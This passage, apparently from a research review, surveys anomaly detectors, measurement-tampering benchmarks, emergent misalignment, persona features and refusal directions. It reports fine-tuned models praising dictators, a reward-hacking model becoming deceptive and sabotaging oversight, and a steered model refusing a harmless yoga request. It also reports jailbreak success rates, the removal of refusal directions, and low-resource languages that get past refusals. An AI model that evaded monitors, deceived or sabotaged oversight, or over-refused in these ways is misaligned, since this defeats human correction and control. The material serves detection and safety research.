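2. For each class, store every on/off pattern that these images produce in one late layer.
3. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ units. Together these patterns form the "comfort zone" of the class.
4. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, raise a warning if the image's pattern is outside that class's comfort zone.

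Suppose the layer has five units and the only stored pattern for the digit 7 is 10110. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts 10010, which differs in one unit, and raises a warning for 01010, which differs in three.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a classifier that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. With γ = 2, the monitor flagged 0.6% of the digits, and the classifier misclassified about 32% of those. Errors were therefore far more common among flagged digits than overall, though most flagged digits were still classified correctly.

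These figures also imply that the monitor missed most of the errors. Out of 10,000 digits, it would flag about 60, including 19 of the 119 mistakes. The other 100 wrongly classified digits produced patterns close to those of correctly classified training images. With γ = 0, the monitor would catch about 82 of the mistakes but flag 766 digits.

Later monitors describe normal activity in other ways, such as which units have the highest values or each unit's usual range of values, according to *Into the Unknown* (2020). *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor for a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. In a laboratory test, the monitor gave false warnings for 0.62% of normal scenes and warned much more often in the dark, at a construction site or with ice on the track.

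The residual stream of a language model has no such on/off switches, so a common choice there is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the activity on the new input, μ is the average activity on familiar inputs, and Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. If two numbers usually rise and fall together, an input that makes one high and the other low has a large distance, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

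### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measure unfamiliarity with sparse autoencoder features. They expected an unfamiliar input to produce activity that these features approximate less well, or that takes more of them, especially rare ones. Their energy score adds the two together:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In this formula, x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation of it, and s is the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data. Feature i has strength zᵢ on this input and is active on a share pᵢ of the training examples.

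Suppose the error is 1.5 times the median and two features are active. One has strength 2 and is active on 1% of training examples, while the other has strength 1 and is active on 10%. The energy is 1.5 + 2 × 4.6 + 1 × 2.2 = 12.9, and most of it comes from the rarer feature. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, and a more common one lowers the energy.

It is hard to tell what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They then added typos to a growing share of the words, one per word, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters.

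The number of different features active during a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, about 30% more features were active than on the clean text. The average energy was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words. Passages from Shakespeare averaged 600.4, so by this measure they were less familiar than simple stories with half their words misspelled.

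The table shows how well three scores distinguished clean stories from misspelled ones, as AUCs.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Entropy did worst here, although it was the strongest predictor of mistakes in de Varda's arithmetic experiment. This hints that a measure that detects unfamiliar inputs well may not predict errors well, or vice versa.

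Suresh and colleagues also tried flagging every text whose energy was more than two standard deviations above the average for clean text. This caught 99.8% of the stories with typos in 80% of their words and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. If one text in 1,000 were that badly misspelled, there would be about 23 false alarms for each correct flag.

The score seems to reflect something about what the model has yet to learn. Training the small model further on high-energy misspelled stories reduced its prediction error by about 3% more than training it on the same number of low-energy ones.

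### Typos and benchmark accuracy

Suresh and colleagues then added typos to the MMLU exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024) fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and its GPT-5-thinking-nano (2025) fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though the latter's written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the typo. The researchers could examine features only in Llama, where the number of active features rose as accuracy fell.

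A drop of almost 16 points is surprisingly large for a typo in one word out of twenty. The researchers repeated the test with a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training. On that version, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy by only 7.4 points, from 53.7% to 46.3%. Part of the drop on the original questions may therefore have come from questions that the model had memorised but could no longer match once they contained typos.

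These results compare averages at different typo rates. They show that typos increase the number of active features and reduce accuracy, but not that the questions with the most extra features were the ones Llama got wrong. Someone could have predicted the same decline from the share of misspelled words, without looking inside the model.

### Jailbreak prompts

The jailbreak experiment comes closer to predicting individual outcomes. Jailbreak prompts are requests worded to make a model break its safety rules. Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 of them to Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model judged that 46% had worked. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token of the prompt than unsuccessful ones.

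The researchers also picked out the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some of that gap comes from choosing features that were more active on successful prompts.

A classifier that used only the number of extra features distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, compared with about 54% for always guessing that a jailbreak would fail. All of these prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the number of extra features could distinguish jailbreaks from strange but harmless requests.

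The researchers then trained Llama to move its features on successful jailbreaks towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

Training a model to process jailbreak prompts the way it processes prompts it already refuses looks like a useful defence, but it is weak evidence that jailbreaks work because they are unfamiliar. This training should produce more refusals whatever the original problem was. To find out what went wrong, researchers would have to examine the model's refusal mechanism.

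### Models with two planted rules

When a model misreads a typo or gives in to a jailbreak, nobody knows for certain whether it used a different mechanism from usual. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow one of two rules depending on the prompt, so that they know which rule it should be using. Several groups have used such models to test practical versions of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center proposed. These versions use statistics about the model's internal activity instead of explanations.

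Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule if the name is "Bob". In the addition task, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model should reject 44 + 22 = 66 and accept 44 + 22 = 76.

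The researchers fitted their detector to Alice's easy questions and then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The change in difficulty matters because, in practice, people can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy enough for them. The detector reached an average AUC of 0.95 using the Mahalanobis distance.

That result was less impressive than it looked because a detector could get a perfect score just from the name in the prompt, as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each role. The detectors learned what was normal from four of the Alice-like names, and the test used only the other twelve and their Bob-like counterparts.

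They tested many detectors on two models. The table gives the average AUC of the detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but were close to guessing on sentiment, even though the models had learned to switch rules in both tasks. The best detector for sentiment reached 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but identifying it would require labelled anomalies.

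EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes Llama's lower scores to its average activity, which differed less between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts than Mistral's did. The size of this difference explained the detectors' performance well. A model can evidently change the rule it follows without changing its overall activity much. Mallen and colleagues also found that the middle layers usually contained the right answer even when the model was answering as Bob, so the two modes probably share a lot of processing.

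More elaborate measurements didn't solve the problem. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a new prompt but had never been active on trusted ones, much like the feature count that Suresh and colleagues used. On Llama its average AUC was 0.74, the same as for the Mahalanobis distance, and the two did well and badly in the same cases. Detectors based on attribution patching sometimes had modest success where the others failed, but they were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds didn't help.

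Having a batch of unlabelled test prompts helped, because Bob's prompts then stood out as a group. The best detector that used such a batch averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance with trusted prompts only. But a detector that needs a batch can't catch a harmful behaviour the first time it occurs.

On Mistral, that detector had an AUC of 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers and 0.93 on questions where they would give the same one, so it was responding mostly to the change of mode, whether or not the change affected the answer. Anomaly detection is meant to do this, but anyone who only wanted to catch wrong answers would count many of these detections as false alarms.

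### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns Christiano's diamond example into a test for language models. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a "robber" and a "protector" then interfere with it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three by adding an equally hard rock and overwriting the code behind the shine and description measurements.

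The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements. They also had a set of simple, trusted programs on which the measurements were always right. On the other programs, the measurements could all be positive even when the diamond was gone, and the task was to find these cases without labelled examples.

One method relies directly on unfamiliarity. The researchers trained a probe, using only programs with three positive measurements, to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones. They treated the programs that looked least like trusted ones as the most likely fakes. This worked well for the diamonds, whether fakes were rare or common. It worked less well on stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor, though it still beat simple baselines.

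On programs that pass their tests but contain mistakes, the probe did worse than the baselines. The model was also worse at predicting whether all the tests would pass (AUC 0.80) than whether all three diamond measurements would be positive (AUC 0.93). The model may not have understood the programs well enough for a probe to find anything useful.

The researchers excluded from the diamond test programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These made up half of the programs they generated. They argue that detecting tampering is useful even when the diamond is safe, because it removes the incentive to tamper. But in these programs something unusual happens and the outcome is good, so excluding them means the test can't show how often the method would raise the false alarm about a clever defence that Christiano describes.

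### Changing the parameters slightly

Inputs can be optimised to defeat detectors that monitor a model's activity. Partly for this reason, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes many small, partly random changes to the model's parameters and measures how each one affects the probability of the unmodified model's answer. If the model handles a new input with the same mechanism as the trusted inputs, changes that disrupt one should also disrupt the others. The score is the average correlation between the effects on the new input and on each trusted input, and a low score signals an anomaly.

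The tests used models trained to reply with a hostile sentence under certain conditions. When the condition was a marker word in the prompt, all the detectors eventually did well, with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Detection was harder when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.55 and the best activity-based detector reached 0.76, while the new method scored 0.98.

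This is a large improvement, but the hostile reply was always the same sentence, which anyone reading the output would notice. Since the method uses the model's answer, some of its success may come from detecting that sentence rather than the mechanism that produced it. In a further test on quirky models, the method separated prompts by the persona's rule as well as by the answer, so the answer probably doesn't explain all of the method's success.

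The method takes much more computation than monitoring activity, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activity monitor to select suspicious inputs and then checking those with their method. The method also depends on a set of inputs for which people trust both the model's answer and the mechanism behind it, though performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of those inputs contained the planted trigger.

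### Unfamiliarity and failure

An unfamiliar input may be handled well, and a familiar-looking one badly. The experiments include examples of every combination:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity looks familiar** | A digit inside the comfort zone that the classifier labels correctly | A sentiment question that a quirky model gets wrong by following Bob's rule, with activity much like that on Alice's questions |
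| **Activity looks unfamiliar** | A digit outside the comfort zone that the classifier still labels correctly | An exam question that Llama gets wrong after someone adds typos |

Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, measured how well unfamiliarity predicts ordinary mistakes. Their image classifier got 20% of ImageNet photographs wrong. They scored ways of predicting these mistakes by roughly the share of flagged images that were real mistakes, averaged over different thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.20. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.32, even with a classifier trained to predict mistakes from it. The entropy of the image classifier's output scored 0.58, and their own method, which follows how the leading classes change over the last layers, scored 0.65.

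These photographs were of the kind the classifier had learned from, so unfamiliarity had less chance to cause mistakes than it would after a large distribution shift. But the result shows that many mistakes have other causes. For example, an ordinary photograph of a dog may be hard to classify because the dog looks like another breed.

Harmful behaviour can also come from a mechanism that is normal for the model. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to work because a hidden behaviour has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend on parameters that hardly affect normal behaviour. The CoinRun agent had no such hidden behaviour. It ran past the moved coin by doing what it had done in every training level, so its activity might have looked familiar throughout. Even if a detector had reacted to the coin's new position, the warning would not have shown whether the agent would fetch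 the coin or ignore it.

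## Does narrow training spread bad behaviour through existing pathways?

A normal mechanism in a model can become dangerous if further training makes the model use it in new contexts. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little longer on a small, specialised dataset. This may also change the model's answers on other subjects in ways that nobody would expect from the dataset.

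### Emergent misalignment

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues presented the best-known example of narrow training spreading bad behaviour. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

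The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports 20% for eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% for a list of 48 they had fixed in advance. In the usual scoring method, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

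*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or in those fine-tuned on insecure code that the prompts described as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to explain the effect, and what the code implies about its writer seems to matter.

Ordinary tests can miss misalignment completely. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that when the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger, the models became misaligned only when the trigger was present.

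Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for this spread. In the first, the model treats bad code as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and it imitates the same kind of author when it answers other questions. In the second, some of the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The first explanation requires a link between bad code and other bad behaviour to exist before fine-tuning, so researchers have looked for one inside the model.

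### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first showed that insecure code isn't special. Incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused even more misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. They then searched for the sparse autoencoder features responsible:

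1. Train an autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity in a middle layer, using some of the text from its original training. This produced 2.1 million features.
2. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the activity of the original model, which researchers call steering, and see whether its answers become misaligned. Subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models and see whether they improve.
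4. Read the texts that activate the most effective features.

The researchers ended up with ten features. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

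Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that imitation, and the model shows the character's other habits too. Some direct support comes from the fine-tuned reasoning models, which sometimes called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

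In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on harmful advice or insecure answers made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering a single feature in a Gemma model trained only on good data raised the rate to 62%. Steering rarely had such an effect when the feature was picked at random from those that had risen the most.

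However, only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected as promising could cause misalignment, and how much a feature rose did not predict how much harm steering it would do. Someone who looked only for the largest internal change would often have picked a feature with no influence on the behaviour.

### Finding the persona before the training

Wang and Vetter both chose their features by examining models that already behaved badly. Nadaf looked for the persona in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and recorded the persona's location before testing any fine-tuned version.

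The model reads the same answer twice, once with an instruction that describes the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that describes the speaker as cautious. Since the answer is identical, any difference in the model's activity while reading it comes from the description of the speaker. Nadaf found the four main directions of this difference separately for each of four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

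Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice and separately added them to the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned as usual | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5% |
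| Original model with persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

The last row is the best evidence for an existing pathway. Nobody had trained this model on bad advice, yet its later layers could already turn activity along these directions into coherent harmful answers. Adding a random vector of the same size did not have this effect.

It is less clear how much a fine-tuned model depends on this route. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third. The remaining misalignment may come through other routes, or removal may work less well at that stage.

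Removing the directions may have produced the 0.0% by stopping the model from learning to be a reckless adviser at all, rather than by stopping a narrow lesson from spreading. With the directions removed, the model no longer gave even the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations, and all the results come from one model.

### What a shared direction shows

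If fine-tuning draws on an existing persona, different harmful datasets should change the model in similar ways. Vetter and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), among others, as finding that fine-tuning in different subjects converges on similar directions for misalignment. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. The similarity between the changes in their activity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications of the same kind.

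A shared direction is weaker evidence of a shared pathway than a shared circuit is, because it describes how the model's activations change at a certain layer but not which components changed them. One fine-tuned model might produce the change through an MLP block in layer 10 and another through attention heads in layer 15, and comparing directions would not reveal the difference.

In Nadaf's other experiments, preventing certain weights from changing along the persona directions during fine-tuning left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% instead of 26.7%. Editing the weights afterwards to clear the directions also failed, because about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the space that the edit was supposed to clear. Knowing the direction was enough to control the behaviour through the model's activity, but not to identify the weights that produce the behaviour.

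Harmless training can also move a model in much the same direction as harmful training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models along directions for seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Llama and Gemma moved along almost exactly the same combination of these traits whether they were trained on school maths problems or harmful medical advice, though the harmful advice moved them further.

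Even the distance a model moves during fine-tuning can be a misleading sign of misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or safe answers. The safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but caused almost no misalignment in any model.

Hunter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes models in some of the same ways whatever trait it is meant to encourage. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared change moves the model back towards its base version, from before developers trained it to be an assistant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning creates strong biases in a model's activity that reveal the subject of the training data. Two models fine-tuned on bad advice might therefore resemble each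 other partly because both learned to give advice.

The best control is a second model fine-tuned on good answers to similar questions, because it should share both the drift and the subject. Vetter used this control to find features, and the persona features still stood out. Drift alone is therefore unlikely to explain the convergence, but this result doesn't show that the models share a circuit.

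### Warnings from inside the model

An internal change would be useful for forecasting if it appeared before the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. When 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

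The feature gave early warning only that the bad data was pushing the model in a direction that would cause harm if there were more such data, which a developer would want to know. The researchers compared separate models trained on different mixtures, so they did not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would later misbehave. That model may have given bad answers too rarely for the test to catch, or it may have been safe.

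A second case is more convincing. A model rewarded during training for cheating on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity had therefore risen alongside a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had not used to select the feature.

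Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate a model's misalignment rate from its position along the seven trait directions, then tested it at 468 points during model training on three new datasets. They counted a point as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous points and gave false alarms at 2.0% of the safe ones. A similar monitor that used only an "evil" direction missed 3.7% and gave false alarms at 25.5%.

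But the better monitor usually detected misalignment as it happened. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before they crossed the threshold, 16 at the checkpoint where they crossed it and four after. All five of its false alarms came in runs that crossed the threshold later, which is slightly encouraging. The researchers recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

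The monitor also needs examples of misalignment from the kind of model it will watch. The version that had worked best, trained on smaller models, missed every dangerous point when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Retraining it on that model reduced the misses to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, where a change from the starting point can look small. Retraining did not fully fix this.

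### Forecasting from the training data

A developer would ideally spot the danger before training. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a way to try. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method can start from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language. The researchers collect the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

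v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To make a forecast from a dataset, they compare each training answer with the answer that the model would have given before training:

score = average of (activity on training answer − activity on model's own answer) · v / ‖v‖

The dot product measures how far the difference points along the vector. Suppose v represents sycophancy, the training answers average 1.9 along it, and the model's own answers average 1.2. The score is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, so training on these answers should make the model more sycophantic. If the score is close to zero, the training answers are about as sycophantic as the model already is, so training should change its sycophancy little.

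The comparison with the model's own answers matters because a question about flattery could give every answer a high value, even a good one. The forecast assumes that training will shift the model towards whatever its training answers represent, and that this change will carry over to other questions.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model first rewrote the same content as questions and answers. Data can therefore strongly activate a harmful persona without teaching the model to adopt it, perhaps because a story about a villain doesn't train the assistant to speak as one. A score based on how villainous the text looks would have wrongly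 predicted that the original documents would cause misalignment. The study did not test Chen's score, which compares answers to the same question.

Nadaf made another forecast from the first step of training. For each of many unrelated questions, the gradient shows whether that step makes a harmful answer more likely relative to a harmless one. These gradient measurements correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preference moved after further training, up to 375 steps later.

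Most of that success comes from predicting which questions are easy to influence, not which dataset is dangerous. The first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code framed as educational, as the theory predicts. But a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the models' actual answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code, the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

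### Asking a model, or training another one

A developer could also describe the planned training to a capable language model and ask what will happen. Hunter and colleagues tested these forecasts on 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They fine-tuned a model towards one trait using 50 example answers, then measured how all the others changed. The table gives the rank correlation between several predictors and these side effects, across three models.

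| Predictor of the side effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Rewarding the trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment and the definitions of the traits, did better than guessing, but trying the fine-tuning on another model was much more informative. The models were no better than Claude at forecasting their own changes, even though one version of the question included five of the training examples. They predicted the direction of the side effect correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

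Some of the side effects would be hard to guess from reading the training data. Training a model to be cooperative made it more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim to be sentient often made it more power-seeking.

This experiment did not test persona vectors as predictors, so it doesn't show whether they would beat a model that reads the data. Fine-tuning a small model on 50 examples takes little compute, so a method that looks inside the original model, such as persona vectors, needs to improve on the 0.71 that these trial runs achieved, or work where trial runs are impractical.

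Nearly all these forecasts are limited to the traits researchers chose to measure. A sycophancy vector can't be used to predict sabotage unless sabotage happens to move the model in the same direction. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by ranking features by how much their activity rose on the training data, without using the questions that had revealed misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone would have had to read through those 100 features and recognise which mattered, and the ranking required an already fine-tuned model.

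### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment can also follow reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for inaccurate answers, many became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than an example answer, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the models already represented. But the side effects of rewarding a trait are only moderately similar to those of training on examples of it (0.42 in the table), so a forecast that works for one kind of training may not work for the other.

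Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread without any reward of its own. Their formula comes from evolutionary biology, where it is called the Price equation. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

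Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and 60% of the flattering answers are correct compared with 40% of the others. A training step rewards only correctness, making every correct answer 10% more likely and every wrong one 10% less likely. On average, the flattering answers become 2% more likely, so their share rises from 50% to 51%. Many such steps could make the model very flattering, although the reward never depended on flattery. By the same arithmetic, a trait that none of the model's answers show can't spread this way.

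The researchers tested the formula on a small Qwen model that solved arithmetic problems with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and they measured how far the model followed wrong hints. The formula closely matched the measured changes. Calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step, so the formula can explain which answers drove a change that has already happened, but it can't yet forecast one.

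In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues address the same problem with a framework meant to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. They report that experiments with different models and training set-ups confirmed the framework.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning will make future models more likely to seek reward, meaning that they work out what will earn reward and do it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. One possible reason is that seeking reward can work in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns nothing in the others.

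In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to make the agent pursue it. If the hypothesis is right, such variety won't always be enough. It removes rules that work only in one setting, such as running to the right, but not a rule like "do whatever earns reward", which fits every training environment as well as the intended behaviour does.

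## Do harmful requests in a new form reach the model's refusal mechanism?

Developers also face the opposite problem, when behaviour they want doesn't carry over to new inputs. For example, they train models to refuse harmful requests, and they need the models to keep refusing when the language, wording or format changes. Refusal is a good test case because researchers know part of the pathway behind it. The familiar inputs are harmful requests in plain English, and the new ones are equally harmful requests written in, say, Korean or formatted as an exam.

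### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Like the later work on persona vectors, they subtracted one average from another:

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

They used 128 requests of each kind and calculated r at every layer for each of the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They then kept the r that best controlled refusal on other requests while changing little else.

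Suppose a model's activity is just two numbers, which average (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0), so only the first number affects a request's position along r. A new request with activity (1.5, 6) is unusual because its second number is far from 2, but its first number is close to the harmless average of 1, so we would expect the model to answer it.

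Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed r from the activity at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal in these models therefore passes through a bottleneck. But the experiment doesn't show which components produce r, or how the model determines which requests to refuse. The researchers also selected r for its effect on refusal, so their result shows that such a direction exists but doesn't rule out others.

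### Several directions with similar effects

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later found more than one refusal direction. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

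Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions made it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed in style, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. With the safety direction removed, however, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. A strong push along any of these directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, even though the model doesn't normally rely on just one. To forecast refusals of harmful requests, it makes sense to measure the direction found on harmful requests.

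*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) as finding that refusal in English depends on a cone of directions. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five such directions in each of three models and tested how well each one separated harmful from harmless requests in 18 languages. Only the first worked well across languages, so the original single direction may still be the most useful for comparing languages.

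The refusal direction's influence also varies between models. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction from models that take spoken input turned between 0% and 75% of refusals into harmful answers, depending on the model.

### Requests in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Removing the refusal direction found in English made the models answer far more requests in the other languages. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and three models then answered around 90% or more of the requests in almost every language.

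This is strong evidence that refusals in these languages depend on a shared mechanism, but some harmful requests can still fail to reach it. With no intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when requests of the same kind form a tight group far from the other kind. The table shows this score and the share of harmful requests that two of the models answered.

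| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

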